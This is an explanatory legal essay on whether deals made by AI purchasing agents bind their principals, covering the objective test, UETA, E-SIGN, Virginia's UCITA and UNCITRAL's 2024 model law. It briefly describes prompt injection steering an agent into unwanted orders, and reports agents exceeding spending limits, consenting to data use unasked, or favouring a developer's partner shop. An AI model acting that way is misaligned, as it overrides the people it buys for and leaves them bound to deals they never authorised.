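# Contracts made by AI agents: when software binds the people it acts for, and what binding commitments do to cooperation

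## What it takes for software to make a contract

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. People make contracts all the time, mostly without paperwork, when they board a bus or order a coffee, and companies make them through employees who have the power to sign. Software can now make them too. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting on outside systems. For example, it can look for a product, negotiate the price and place the order. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. When the other side also uses an agent, the two programs can make a deal that nobody reads before it takes effect, or even afterwards.

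Lawyers ask whether a deal made by an AI agent is a contract, whom it binds, and what happens if the software made a mistake. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, ask whether agents cooperate better when they can make binding commitments.

### The elements of a contract

Suppose a small manufacturer tells its AI agent to buy up to 100 sensors at no more than $12 each. The agent finds a seller that also uses an AI agent. After some negotiation, the seller's agent writes that it will supply 100 sensors at $11 each within ten days, and the buyer's agent replies that it accepts.

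In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a lawyer would check this exchange for four things. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a simple yes would complete the deal, and it must show that the person making it is willing to be bound. The seller's message qualifies because it states a quantity, price and date. Acceptance is an unqualified yes. If the buyer's agent had answered "yes, at $10", it would have rejected the offer and made a counter-offer, which the seller's agent could accept or reject. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in return for the other's promise, here $1,100 and 100 sensors. Courts rarely consider whether the exchange was a good one, but they do require an exchange, so a bare promise of a gift normally is not a contract. French and German law do not require consideration. Finally, the parties must intend their deal to have legal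 consequences. Courts presume this intention between businesses but are reluctant to find it in, for example, a promise to cook dinner.

An exchange can have all four and still fail. A void contract never had any legal effect; an agreement to commit a crime is the usual example. A voidable contract is valid until a party with the right to undo it does so. If a seller lied about the goods, the buyer can call the deal off or keep the goods anyway. The distinction can decide who bears a loss once the buyer has resold the goods. Under a void contract the buyer never owned the sensors, so the seller can usually reclaim them even from someone who later bought them in good faith. Under a voidable one, that later purchaser normally keeps them if the resale came before the seller undid the contract, which is more likely when software resells within seconds.

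### The objective test

Offer, acceptance and consideration are easy to find in the sensor exchange, but intention is harder. The manufacturer's owner had never heard of this seller, had not seen the price and may have been asleep. The software is not a legal person, so it has no intention that a court could count. If a contract requires two minds to agree on the same terms, this exchange seems to lack both.

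Courts stopped looking for a literal meeting of minds long before there were computers. Under the objective test, a judge asks what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have taken the words and conduct to mean, whatever the speaker privately thought. The classic English statement comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer had bought new oats believing they were old. It says that a person who behaves so that a reasonable observer would think he agreed is bound as if he had. Virginia's highest court applied the idea to a harder case in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Zehmer, after some drinking, had written out a sale of the family farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take it seriously.

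Failing to read the terms doesn't release a party from them either. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), decided under English law, a café owner in Wales signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print and was still bound by it.

The buyer never read the sensor deal, but chose the agent, gave it a task and a means of payment, and let it write to suppliers. A reasonable supplier would conclude that the buyer meant to be bound by the agent's orders. The buyer formed this general intention in advance, much as a shop owner who installs a self-service till intends every sale it rings up without knowing about any of them.

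This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Courts generally do not let a party rely on the test if that party knew the other side meant something else, and it is unclear what counts as knowing when only a program saw the message. The test also assumes that the message was the buyer's. Treating software's output as the act of a particular person, which lawyers call attribution, requires its own rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, contains one.

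### From vending machines to AI agents

People have long made contracts with nobody present on the other side. When a driver puts coins into a parking machine, no one at the car park company knows about it. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer before any customer arrives, by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. If the machine sells one product at one price, the owner knows the terms of every contract in advance, but not who the customer will be.

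Electronic data interchange (EDI), which large firms adopted from the 1970s, removed people from both sides of the transaction. A retailer's stock system detects a shortage and sends a purchase order in a standard format, and the supplier's system checks and confirms it. The firms had often already signed a paper agreement that such messages would bind them, so the automated orders relied on an ordinary contract made by people. With trading algorithms, the terms were no longer fixed in advance. These algorithms set price, quantity and timing in response to a market, faster than anyone can follow, and the firm that runs one cannot say in advance which trades it will make. The firm still trades on an exchange whose rules every member has accepted, and in the simpler systems a person wrote the strategy as a set of rules.

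An AI agent may have neither the rulebook nor the written strategy. Unlike a traditional program, an agent that uses a language model can complete tasks without explicit step-by-step instructions (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can bargain with a stranger in ordinary English over terms that neither principal thought about.

Software also differs in whether it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Vending machines, most EDI systems and many trading programs are deterministic, even though trading programs can behave surprisingly in a fast market. Agents built on language models usually are not. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it typically picks one by a weighted random draw. An agent that runs the same negotiation twice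 may therefore settle at $11 the first time and $11.60 the second, or agree to a no-returns clause that it had earlier refused. Operators can reduce the randomness, but tiny differences in how the servers do their arithmetic can still change which word is picked.

At first sight, the randomness in an AI agent's output makes little difference to the objective test. The seller receives a message that accepts an offer, and the random draw behind it is as invisible to the seller as Zehmer's joke was to the buyer. The randomness matters more when a court has to look behind the message. Whoever wrote a fixed rule can be said to have decided, in a general way, on everything it would produce, and the court can then ask what that person knew or wanted. The principal of an AI agent has chosen, at most, a range of likely results. Proof is also harder, because rerunning an agent may show only what it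 might have done, whereas an expert can rerun a deterministic program on the logged input and show why it did what it did. Even a supplier that has dealt with the same agent a hundred times knows only its tendencies and can't be sure what it will do next.

### What purchasing agents do now

As of early December 2026, mass-market agents that buy things for consumers are about three months old. Meta launched Muse on September 8, promising it could fill out forms and negotiate for its users. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports figures from Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up by October 21. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, also appeared in September. They can browse, send email and make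 purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2 OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). They are on by default for enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

How much business this amounts to depends on the measure. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, publishes a running count of the orders that agents place with its merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agent orders over the five days to Cyber Monday, November 30, at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, and Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29. But Forter gives no absolute numbers, so the total could still be small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore,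 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. All payments through Stripe over the same period of 2025 came to $40 billion, two thousand times as much. Reluctance is part of the explanation. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a finding that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

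Who makes the final decision matters more in law than the amount, and at present the user usually makes it. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announces the payment system for Dots, likewise promises a security check on every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Such a purchase is legally close to one the user makes through a browser, because the user has seen at least the item and the price.

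That may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that it should not last, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Wagman, who founded an AI company, expects users to approve the instruction instead of each transaction, and gives an example of how that can go wrong. A user asks for a family holiday within $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counter-offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered. On the objective test, each booking probably binds the user, because each merchant saw an ordinary order.

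In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through the shop's own web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. The rest used protocols that give the agent direct access to the shop's checkout. Deals between two agents are the next step. According to Osmonbekov, Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for consumers' agents to deal with businesses' agents.

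### Three ways the sensor deal can go

The manufacturer's instruction allowed up to 100 sensors at no more than $12 each, or at most $1,200 in total. We assume that nobody approves the purchase before it is made.

- The unread deal: the agents agree on 100 sensors at $11. Everything is within the limits, and no person on either side has looked at it.
- The oversized order: the buyer's agent orders 1,000 sensors at $11. The price is fine, but the quantity is ten times what the buyer allowed and the bill is $11,000. The seller has no way of knowing about the limit.
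- The misplaced decimal: the seller's agent quotes $1.10 where the seller's price list has $11, and the buyer's agent takes 100 for $110. The buyer's agent has followed its instructions exactly. The mistake is the seller's, and the price is low enough that an experienced human buyer might have suspected one.

The only doubt about the unread deal is whether anyone intended it, and the objective test largely resolves that. Whether the oversized order is binding depends on authority, the power to bind a principal. Authority exists if the principal actually gave it, or if it reasonably appeared to the other side that the principal had. The misplaced decimal is a unilateral mistake, an error by one party that may undo the contract if the other party knew or should have known of it.

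### Binding in court and reliable in advance

Whether the law holds the principal to a deal is a separate question from whether the other agent can rely on the deal beforehand. Suppose the law is clear that the manufacturer owes $1,100 on the unread deal. The seller's agent still has to decide, before any money arrives, whether to ship. The prospect of a court judgment gives it little assurance if a lawsuit would cost more than $1,100, if the buyer is in another country, or if nobody can establish which firm was behind the buyer's agent. Conversely, if a trusted third party holds the buyer's money and releases it on delivery, the seller's agent can safely ship even if the law is unclear about whether there is a contract.

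A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it is impossible or would be worse for whoever made it than keeping it. An enforceable contract can make a promise credible, and so can a deposit or a reputation that the promisor needs to keep.

The need for a contract is easiest to see when the buyer must pay and the seller must ship at the same moment, neither can see what the other does, and the two will never deal again. Whether or not the seller ships, the buyer does better by keeping the money. The seller likewise does better by keeping the sensors. So neither performs, and they lose a trade both wanted. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Credible promises on both sides would solve the problem, provided that each party would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise.

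It is hard for an AI agent to make a credible commitment. Its output varies from run to run, and its principal can rewrite its instructions overnight, so a record of keeping commitments is weaker evidence that it will keep the next one than it would be for a person. Credible commitments can also serve purposes other than cooperation. For example, if a seller's agent provably cannot go below $12 and no other supplier is available, the manufacturer's agent will pay $12 for sensors it could otherwise have bought for $11.

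## How US statutes treat electronic agents

Most American contract law is state law, so a lawyer with a dispute about the sensor deal would usually start with one state's version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers, wrote UETA as a model text, which has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have enacted it with minor variations, and New York has not. For example, the Massachusetts General Court's provision on contracts between programs, *Automated transactions; contracts*, matches the model almost word for word.

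The model comes with official comments, in which the drafters explain each section. The comments are not law, but judges often follow them. They contain nearly everything the drafters wrote about artificial intelligence.

UETA has the narrow purpose of removing legal obstacles to electronic contracts and records. In 1999 many laws were still written for paper contracts and receipts. The drafters' introductory note cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their canceled checks. Under section 7 of UETA, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because it is electronic. The note stresses that UETA is not a general law of contract. The act leaves attribution and mistake, the two matters most likely to cause trouble with AI agents, to existing law.

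### The agreement to deal electronically

UETA applies only between parties who have each agreed to do business electronically (section 5). They don't need a contract saying so, because a court can infer the agreement from the circumstances, including what the parties did. In an example from the comments, Joe hands out a business card with his work e-mail address, and people can reasonably conclude that he accepts e-mails about that business, though not necessarily about anything else. A clause on page 3 of a printed form is unlikely to be enough to show that a buyer agreed if the buyer has never dealt with the seller electronically.

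Section 5 of UETA requires the parties to agree to deal by electronic means. The firms in the sensor deal had never heard of each other and, unlike most EDI partners, had signed nothing in advance, but their conduct is probably enough to show agreement. The manufacturer gave its agent a way to write to suppliers, and the seller put an agent online to answer buyers. Section 5 does not separately require either side to agree to deal with a machine, so a seller who believed that a human buyer was writing the messages could not keep the deal outside UETA on that ground alone. Either firm may still insist on paper for its next deal, and it cannot waive this right.

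### What counts as an electronic agent

The term "electronic agent" is older than UETA. Fischer's *Computers as Agents* discusses a definition that drafters had added in the mid-1990s to a proposed revision of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on sales of goods. Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual".

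The same section defines an automated transaction as one in which no individual reviews the messages of one or both parties in the ordinary course. The comments give the examples of an online bookshop whose website takes and confirms a customer's order, and a carmaker whose stock system orders parts from a supplier's system by EDI. Purchases now made through Muse or ChatGPT are usually automated transactions too, even though shoppers approve each one, because nobody at the shop reviews the order.

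Both agents in the sensor deal easily meet this definition, which doesn't require a fixed or deterministic program. Proskauer concludes only that today's AI agents "arguably" qualify. Its caution comes from the comments, where the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasoned that a person should answer for a program because an electronic agent is a tool. Whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". The Conference assumed that such a program could act only within its preset programming.

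They also saw that the assumption might fail. Citing a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, they described computers that learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones. They thought it conceivable that machines able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" would appear while the act was still useful. If so, they wrote, courts may interpret the definition to recognize the new capabilities.

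The comment does not explain what "accordingly" means. A court might read the definition broadly, so that programs that choose their own steps count as electronic agents and the act supports their contracts. Or it might reason that a program with something like a will of its own is no longer a tool, and that the act does not cover it. The broad reading is more plausible because it fits the words of the definition, and the comments to section 6 encourage courts to apply the act to "new and unforeseen technologies". It also avoids an odd result of the narrow reading, under which contracts made by a simple reordering script would have clear statutory support but those made by a far more capable AI agent would depend on the common law.

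Proskauer sees a deeper problem in that the act does not allow for a program whose actions result from its own intent. If people answer for tools because tools have no will, that reason might not extend to such a program. But a will of its own would not by itself release the firm that set the program to work. An employer is bound by the contracts an employee makes with authority, even though the employee has a will too. The program's will might, however, change which body of law a court applies.

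### Whose act the message was

Suppose the seller ships the sensors and the manufacturer refuses to pay, claiming it never sent an acceptance. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording is nearly circular on its own, but according to the comments, a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents. A purchase order is therefore a firm's act whether the owner or an authorized employee types it, or a computer issues it because the stock figures matched programmed conditions. The drafters explained that the rule is meant to ensure that nobody attributes the record to the machine instead of the person behind it.

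This is enough for the unread deal. The agent did what the manufacturer had set it up to do, so its acceptance was the manufacturer's act.

The oversized order is harder. The comments mention authority in the employee example but not in the computer example, perhaps because the drafters did not think of a computer as able to exceed its authority. The computer example could mean that whatever a firm's program sends is the firm's act, in which case the manufacturer has ordered 1,000 sensors, or it could cover only a program that follows its instructions. Section 9 does not settle the point because, according to its comments, it leaves existing rules on attribution unchanged. The introductory note does not settle it either. It states without qualification that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", but also that attribution is a matter for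 law outside the act. A court would have to use the objective test, or the law of agency if that applies to software at all.

The seller may use any evidence to attribute the message to the manufacturer, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a log of the account that sent it. UETA calls such checks security procedures but gives them no automatic legal effect, so a stronger procedure is only better evidence. The drafters expected sellers to need this evidence when a buyer blamed a hacker for the message.

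AI agents complicate that defence. In an attack called prompt injection, text hidden in a web page can lead an agent that reads the page to treat the text as new instructions. The resulting order comes from the buyer's own agent, through the buyer's account and with a valid key, so the security procedure correctly shows where the message came from but not who caused it. Section 9 again leaves it to other law whether such an order is still the buyer's act.

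Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on the context in which it was created and on any agreement between the parties. The manufacturer could therefore admit that the acceptance was its own and still argue that there was no contract, or that the contract is voidable.

### Forming a contract that nobody read

Under Section 14, the parties' electronic agents may form a contract by interacting with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and an individual may also form a contract, for example if the seller's human sales clerk knows, or has reason to know, that clicking a button will complete the order.

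According to the comment to section 14, the reason is that the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The objective test gives much the same result for the sensor deal, but under section 14 the seller does not have to argue the point. In a UETA state, the manufacturer cannot defend itself on the ground that everyone was asleep when the deal was made.

Proskauer raises two problems with the phrase about programming and use. It is unclear what counts as programming, and the phrase appears to be based on the assumption that whoever programs a machine wants roughly what its user wants. This was usually true of EDI, where the carmaker set the conditions for reordering parts. With an AI agent, the AI company trains the model and the manufacturer types a request, so their aims may differ. Proskauer gives the example of a developer who builds an agent to favor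 a particular online shop, even when the shop is a bad deal for the user.

This would matter a good deal if a contract required the user to have an intention about each term. It matters less if the user only has to intend that the agent make purchases. The comment is easier to defend on that reading, because "use" alone supplies the intention. A buyer whose agent favors the developer's partner has probably still made a contract with the partner. The buyer's complaint is against the developer, and it may fail. Proskauer notes that the terms of service for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and even required users to cover claims arising from their use. Consumer law or an unfair-terms argument might defeat such a clause.

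Section 14 provides only that a contract "may" be formed, so the seller must still prove an offer, an acceptance and consideration. If the buyer's agent had replied "yes, at $10", that would have been a counter-offer, and section 14 would not make it an acceptance. The deal must also satisfy any requirement of written evidence. American law generally requires a signed writing for sales of goods of $500 or more, and the unread deal is worth $1,100. Electronic messages can meet that requirement. In one of the comments' illustrations, an exchange of e-mails about 100 widgets for $1,000 meets it, but the same exchange without a quantity does not. The comments also accept as a signature a firm's name on an order that its computer issued.

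Section 14(3) expressly provides that the terms of the contract also depend on other law. This may be the more important limit, since an AI agent can accept terms its user never thought about. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented, without asking, to the use of the person's data for personalized advertising, because it had concluded that this step was required. Under section 14, the lack of human review doesn't prevent a contract for the subscription, but the data clause isn't necessarily part of that contract. A court would have to apply the ordinary rules on notice and assent, which developed around people who could have read the screen.

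### Errors by people and errors by machines

Section 10 is the only part of UETA that lets a party undo a mistaken message. It covers a change or error in a transmission between the parties. In the comments' example, a change occurs when a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's system turns the order into 1,000, while an error occurs when the buyer types 1,000 but means 100.

The main protection is for people who deal with machines. Imagine that a hobbyist orders directly from the seller's agent and types 1,000 sensors instead of 10. The hobbyist can undo the order if the seller's agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and if, on learning of it, the hobbyist:

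- promptly notifies the seller of the error and of having had no intention to be bound by the order;
- takes reasonable steps to return the sensors, or to destroy them if the seller prefers;
- has not used them or received any benefit from them.

The conditions are strict enough that someone who mistakenly buys information may be unable to undo the purchase, because merely having had access to it can count as a benefit. The same applies to goods that change in value before the buyer can return them. But a seller cannot remove the protection by contract and can avoid it only by providing a safeguard, such as a confirmation screen. The drafters intended the rule to encourage such safeguards. They reasoned that a person who errs when dealing with another person can often correct the mistake before anyone acts on it, whereas a machine may already have shipped the goods.

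This protection does not cover someone whose machine makes the mistake. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in its comments that the protection "applies only to errors made by individuals" and that an error by the electronic agent is a system error. The general law of mistake governs such an error unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

The law of mistake governs both of the sensor deals that go wrong. In the deal with the misplaced decimal, no individual erred, because the seller's agent misquoted the price and the buyer's agent accepted it. The oversized order resembles the comments' example of a change, except that the buyer in that example had sent an order for 100, while here the manufacturer gave its agent a limit and the agent itself composed the order for 1,000. Whether this is called a change, an error or neither makes little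 difference, because without an agreed procedure the law of mistake applies in every case.

The result could be different if the firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the seller's agent had to send the list price with every quote, and the buyer's agent had to compare the two figures. If the seller's agent sent a quote of $1.10 with the list price of $11 and the buyer's agent skipped the comparison, section 10(1) would let the seller undo the sale, because the seller followed the procedure and the buyer would have noticed the error by following it too. This rule applies to both human and machine errors, so it is the one part of section 10 well suited to dealings between two AI agents. Strangers making a single purchase will rarely have such an agreement, although a common protocol for agents could include one.

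In 1999 the gap was easier to justify because the machine usually belonged to a business, which could test it, and the individual was the customer. Now a consumer who shops through an AI agent is the one using the machine. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Section 10 would have given the user a way to undo the order if they had typed the wrong quantity into a shop without a confirmation screen, but it does not apply when the user's own agent misreads the request.

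The outcome is less clear when the person and the agent both contribute to an error. Section 10 protects people who make errors in dealing with someone else's agent, but a user who gives an agent the wrong travel dates has arguably made the error in dealing with their own. If the airline's website displayed a confirmation page to the agent but the user never saw it, the airline would argue that it had provided the opportunity for correction that the act requires. The user would answer that no person had that opportunity. The act's wording supports the airline somewhat better, but the confirmation screen the drafters had in mind was for an individual to read.

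TinyFish reports that a preliminary working-group memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final act contains no such list. A user whose agent was hijacked can still argue under section 9 that the order was not the user's act, and one whose agent malfunctioned can plead mistake, but there is no obvious equivalent defence for unpredictable operation. That defence would also have been the most troublesome of the four. An agent built on a language model is somewhat unpredictable even when it works properly, so the defence could have let its user escape almost any contract it made.

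### Virginia's relief for electronic mistakes

One American statute does give courts a specific power to deal with software errors. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is a separate model law for deals in software, data and other computer information. Towle's *E-Signatures* records that Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), section 59.1-502.6, two electronic agents form a contract if their operations indicate acceptance of an offer. But a court "may grant appropriate relief" if those operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like".

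UCITA would not normally govern a sale of sensors, which are goods. But if the seller's agent had offered a license for sensor data at $1.10 when the list price was $11, a Virginia court could grant relief without first deciding whose state of mind counts or fitting a program's error into a doctrine about human beliefs. This is an advantage over UETA, but the outcome is uncertain because the section does not define electronic mistake or specify the relief, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. For instance, it is unclear whether an agent that strikes a poor bargain has made an electronic mistake or merely bargained badly.

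Another part of the section suits older software, such as web forms, better than AI agents. When an individual deals with an electronic agent, the contract excludes any term the individual adds while having reason to know that the agent cannot react to it. A web form would process an order whatever the customer typed in the comments box. An AI agent can respond to a condition such as "only if returns are free", so a customer has much less reason to think that the condition will have no effect.

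### The federal E-SIGN Act and New York

Congress passed its own statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in June 2000. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, so long as an agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The rule covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and its wording is the same in the 2022 edition on Justia.

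E-SIGN's rule is weaker than section 14 of UETA, which states that two programs may form a contract. E-SIGN only removes one reason for holding that they did not. It also makes attribution an express condition without defining it. According to TinyFish's review of the legislative history, a Senate report on the predecessor bill left attribution to the common law. E-SIGN therefore gives a court no more help than UETA does with the oversized order. E-SIGN also has no equivalent of UETA's section 10, so even the hobbyist who typed the wrong number would have to rely on other law.

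The attribution clause caused little trouble for two decades. TinyFish argues convincingly that courts had no need to develop a theory of attribution because it is obvious whose act it was when a program does exactly what someone specified. It reports that the clause has barely been tested in litigation, and that the nearest thing to a test is a 2020 Singapore decision about trading programs, which the court treated as deterministic.

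E-SIGN plays a secondary role in most states, because section 7002 allows a state to displace section 7001 by enacting UETA as the conference approved it in 1999. A state that writes alternative rules on electronic records or signatures must keep them consistent with E-SIGN and may not favor a particular technology. These limits might prevent a legislature from, for example, recognizing agents' signatures only if they were made with one company's system. They probably would not prevent a new rule about mistakes by AI agents, because section 7001(b) preserves the law on parties' rights and obligations, except for requirements of writing, signature or paper.

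New York relies on its Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which gives electronic records the same force as paper ones. According to Proskauer, the act neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them, and a New York court could apply E-SIGN or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. A state appellate court has held that E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts is part of New York law, even for transactions that do not affect interstate commerce. The unread deal would therefore probably bind a New York manufacturer too. But the manufacturer's lawyers could argue about intention without having to overcome a state statute, and the seller could rely on the federal rule only if it established attribution.

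## How UNCITRAL's instruments treat automated systems

If the seller of the sensors is in Thailand and the buyer is in Ohio, American statutes may not be the only law that matters. Kern notes in *From Code to Consent* that rules such as the EU's Rome I Regulation let a party invoke its own country's law to argue that it never agreed to a contract. A seller whose home law gave no legal effect to a program's messages might therefore escape a deal that would have bound the buyer.

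The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tries to reduce such differences. It is the UN's main legal body for international trade, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*, and it prepares texts on subjects from insolvency to the sale of goods. Its model laws, like UETA, have no force until a legislature enacts them, and a state may change them or leave parts out. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that join it. UNCITRAL has used both forms for contracts made by software, with a model law in 1996, a convention in 2005 and another model law in 2024.

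### The texts of 1996 and 2005

UNCITRAL wrote the Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) when automated contracting mostly meant EDI. Article 11 gives contracts made by electronic message the same validity as others. Article 13(2)(b), which Kern quotes, treats a message as the sender's own if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". This wording suits EDI, but with a rented AI agent it raises the question of whether typing a request counts as programming, as UETA's comment on programming and use also does.

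By July 2024 more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 law, according to the Guide to Enactment (UNCITRAL, 2025), the official commentary on UNCITRAL's newest model law. Few states enacted the paragraphs of Article 13 that let a recipient rely on some messages sent by an unauthorized person. In a note on its e-commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) suggests that this may be because those paragraphs go beyond identifying the sender and decide who bears a loss.

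The Electronic Communications Convention (2005) was the first UNCITRAL text with explicit rules on contracts between programs. Under article 12, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did or the resulting contract. Section 14 of UETA has a similar effect. Article 14 of the Convention lets a person who makes an input error when dealing with another party's automated system withdraw the mistaken part of the message if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must give notice as soon as possible and must not have used or received any material benefit from the goods. UETA's version also requires reasonable steps to return or destroy the goods.

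Neither text protects a party whose software makes the mistake. Kern reports that the Convention's drafters, in their explanatory note, thought future systems might be able to act autonomously, "at least in theory". The Convention applies only to contracts between parties in different states. It was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the 2024 law, although more than 30 had copied its main rules into their domestic law.

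### What the 2024 law covers

The Model Law on Automated Contracting began with a 2018 Czech proposal that UNCITRAL's secretariat follow legal developments in AI and smart contracts (programs that can carry out a contract automatically). UNCITRAL adopted the law by consensus on July 11, 2024. That December, without a vote, the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024).

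The law has ten short articles. It assumes that a country already has a law on electronic transactions, preferably one based on the earlier texts, and a general law of contract. It applies to forming a contract and to everything that happens under it afterwards, including changing or ending it. It also covers consumer deals and financial trading, but a country's consumer and financial rules take priority.

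Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" is included so that a system can meet the definition even if someone supervises it. The definition covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, which removes the doubt that UETA's comments left about less predictable programs. An agent built on a language model is therefore clearly an automated system.

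### Recognition, computer code and changing data

Article 5 repeats the 2005 rule that a contract cannot be denied validity solely because no human reviewed it, and extends the rule to individual actions. UNCITRAL gives the example of an insurer's system that rejects a claim. Like the federal E-SIGN Act, the article only removes one objection to a contract. It does not override an agreement between the parties that certain steps need a human.

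In 2024, UNCITRAL delegates disagreed about whether to add a rule for contracts that people make but software performs, and the Commission made the rule optional. According to UNCITRAL's record of the debate, some delegates wanted the rule for smart contracts, while others worried it would suggest that there had been a legal problem with automated performance.

Article 6 covers contracts whose terms are in computer code and contracts that incorporate changing data, such as a market price. Both features are common in automated deals but not unique to them. Suppose the two agents agree that the sensors will cost whatever a named price feed shows on the day of delivery. A court cannot refuse to enforce the contract just because nobody knew the figure when the agents agreed, but it may still find the terms too uncertain, or the practice unfair, under its ordinary law. One suggestion in the debate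 was that UNCITRAL should do more work on how parties manage and document changes in the data, but the prevailing view was that the text was sufficient. A buyer and seller who disagree about what the feed showed will therefore have to rely on the usual rules of evidence.

### Attribution under article 7

Article 7 ranks the rules for deciding whose act an output was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, either in a contract between themselves or by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure decides. For example, a marketplace's rules could treat any order from an agent logged in to a customer's account as the customer's order.

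Without such a procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively, and lists factors that may help to identify that person:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
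- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

The person need not have known what the system was doing. In the sensor deal, the manufacturer deployed the agent, set its budget and would receive the goods, so the order is the manufacturer's. The AI company controls how the model works in general, but it did not start this purchase and has no use for sensors.

The factors can point in different directions. A developer who builds a shopping agent to favor a partner's store has some control over the choice and gets some benefit from it. The shopper who asked for the purchase and receives the goods probably still has the stronger link, but the factors on the list aren't weighted. One proposal was to put the "strongest link" test into the article itself, but opponents cautioned against introducing a novel legal concept, and the Commission moved the test to the Guide. Delegates also couldn't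 agree on what "that purpose" meant. It could mean the purpose of making a contract, in which case a court might have to examine what the user wanted, or the purpose of carrying out the action, which would make the rule circular. They kept the phrase and left the explanation to the Guide. Without the Guide, the enacted words give a judge little more guidance than UETA's test of whether a record "was the act of the person".

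Article 7(3) is clearer than UETA. A court may not refuse to attribute an action "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". So if the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 sensors, the manufacturer cannot deny that the order was its own solely because it expected 100 at most.

In the 2024 law, attribution only identifies the person behind an output, so that nobody treats the system itself as the one who acted. It does not decide whether the manufacturer has to pay for 1,000 sensors. Whether the person is bound, can undo the contract or owes damages depends on other law, which article 7(4) preserves. UNCITRAL separated attribution from these questions because it did not want article 7 to change countries' substantive law, which differs a good deal on them. Attribution is usually just the step before a court applies its own rules on liability. Agency law also still applies. If a purchasing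 firm runs the AI agent for a client, the order may be the firm's act under article 7 and still bind the client under agency law.

Attribution in this sense also differs from authentication, which means checking that a message came from the system it appears to come from. If the manufacturer claims that a stranger forged the acceptance, article 7 does not help resolve that claim.

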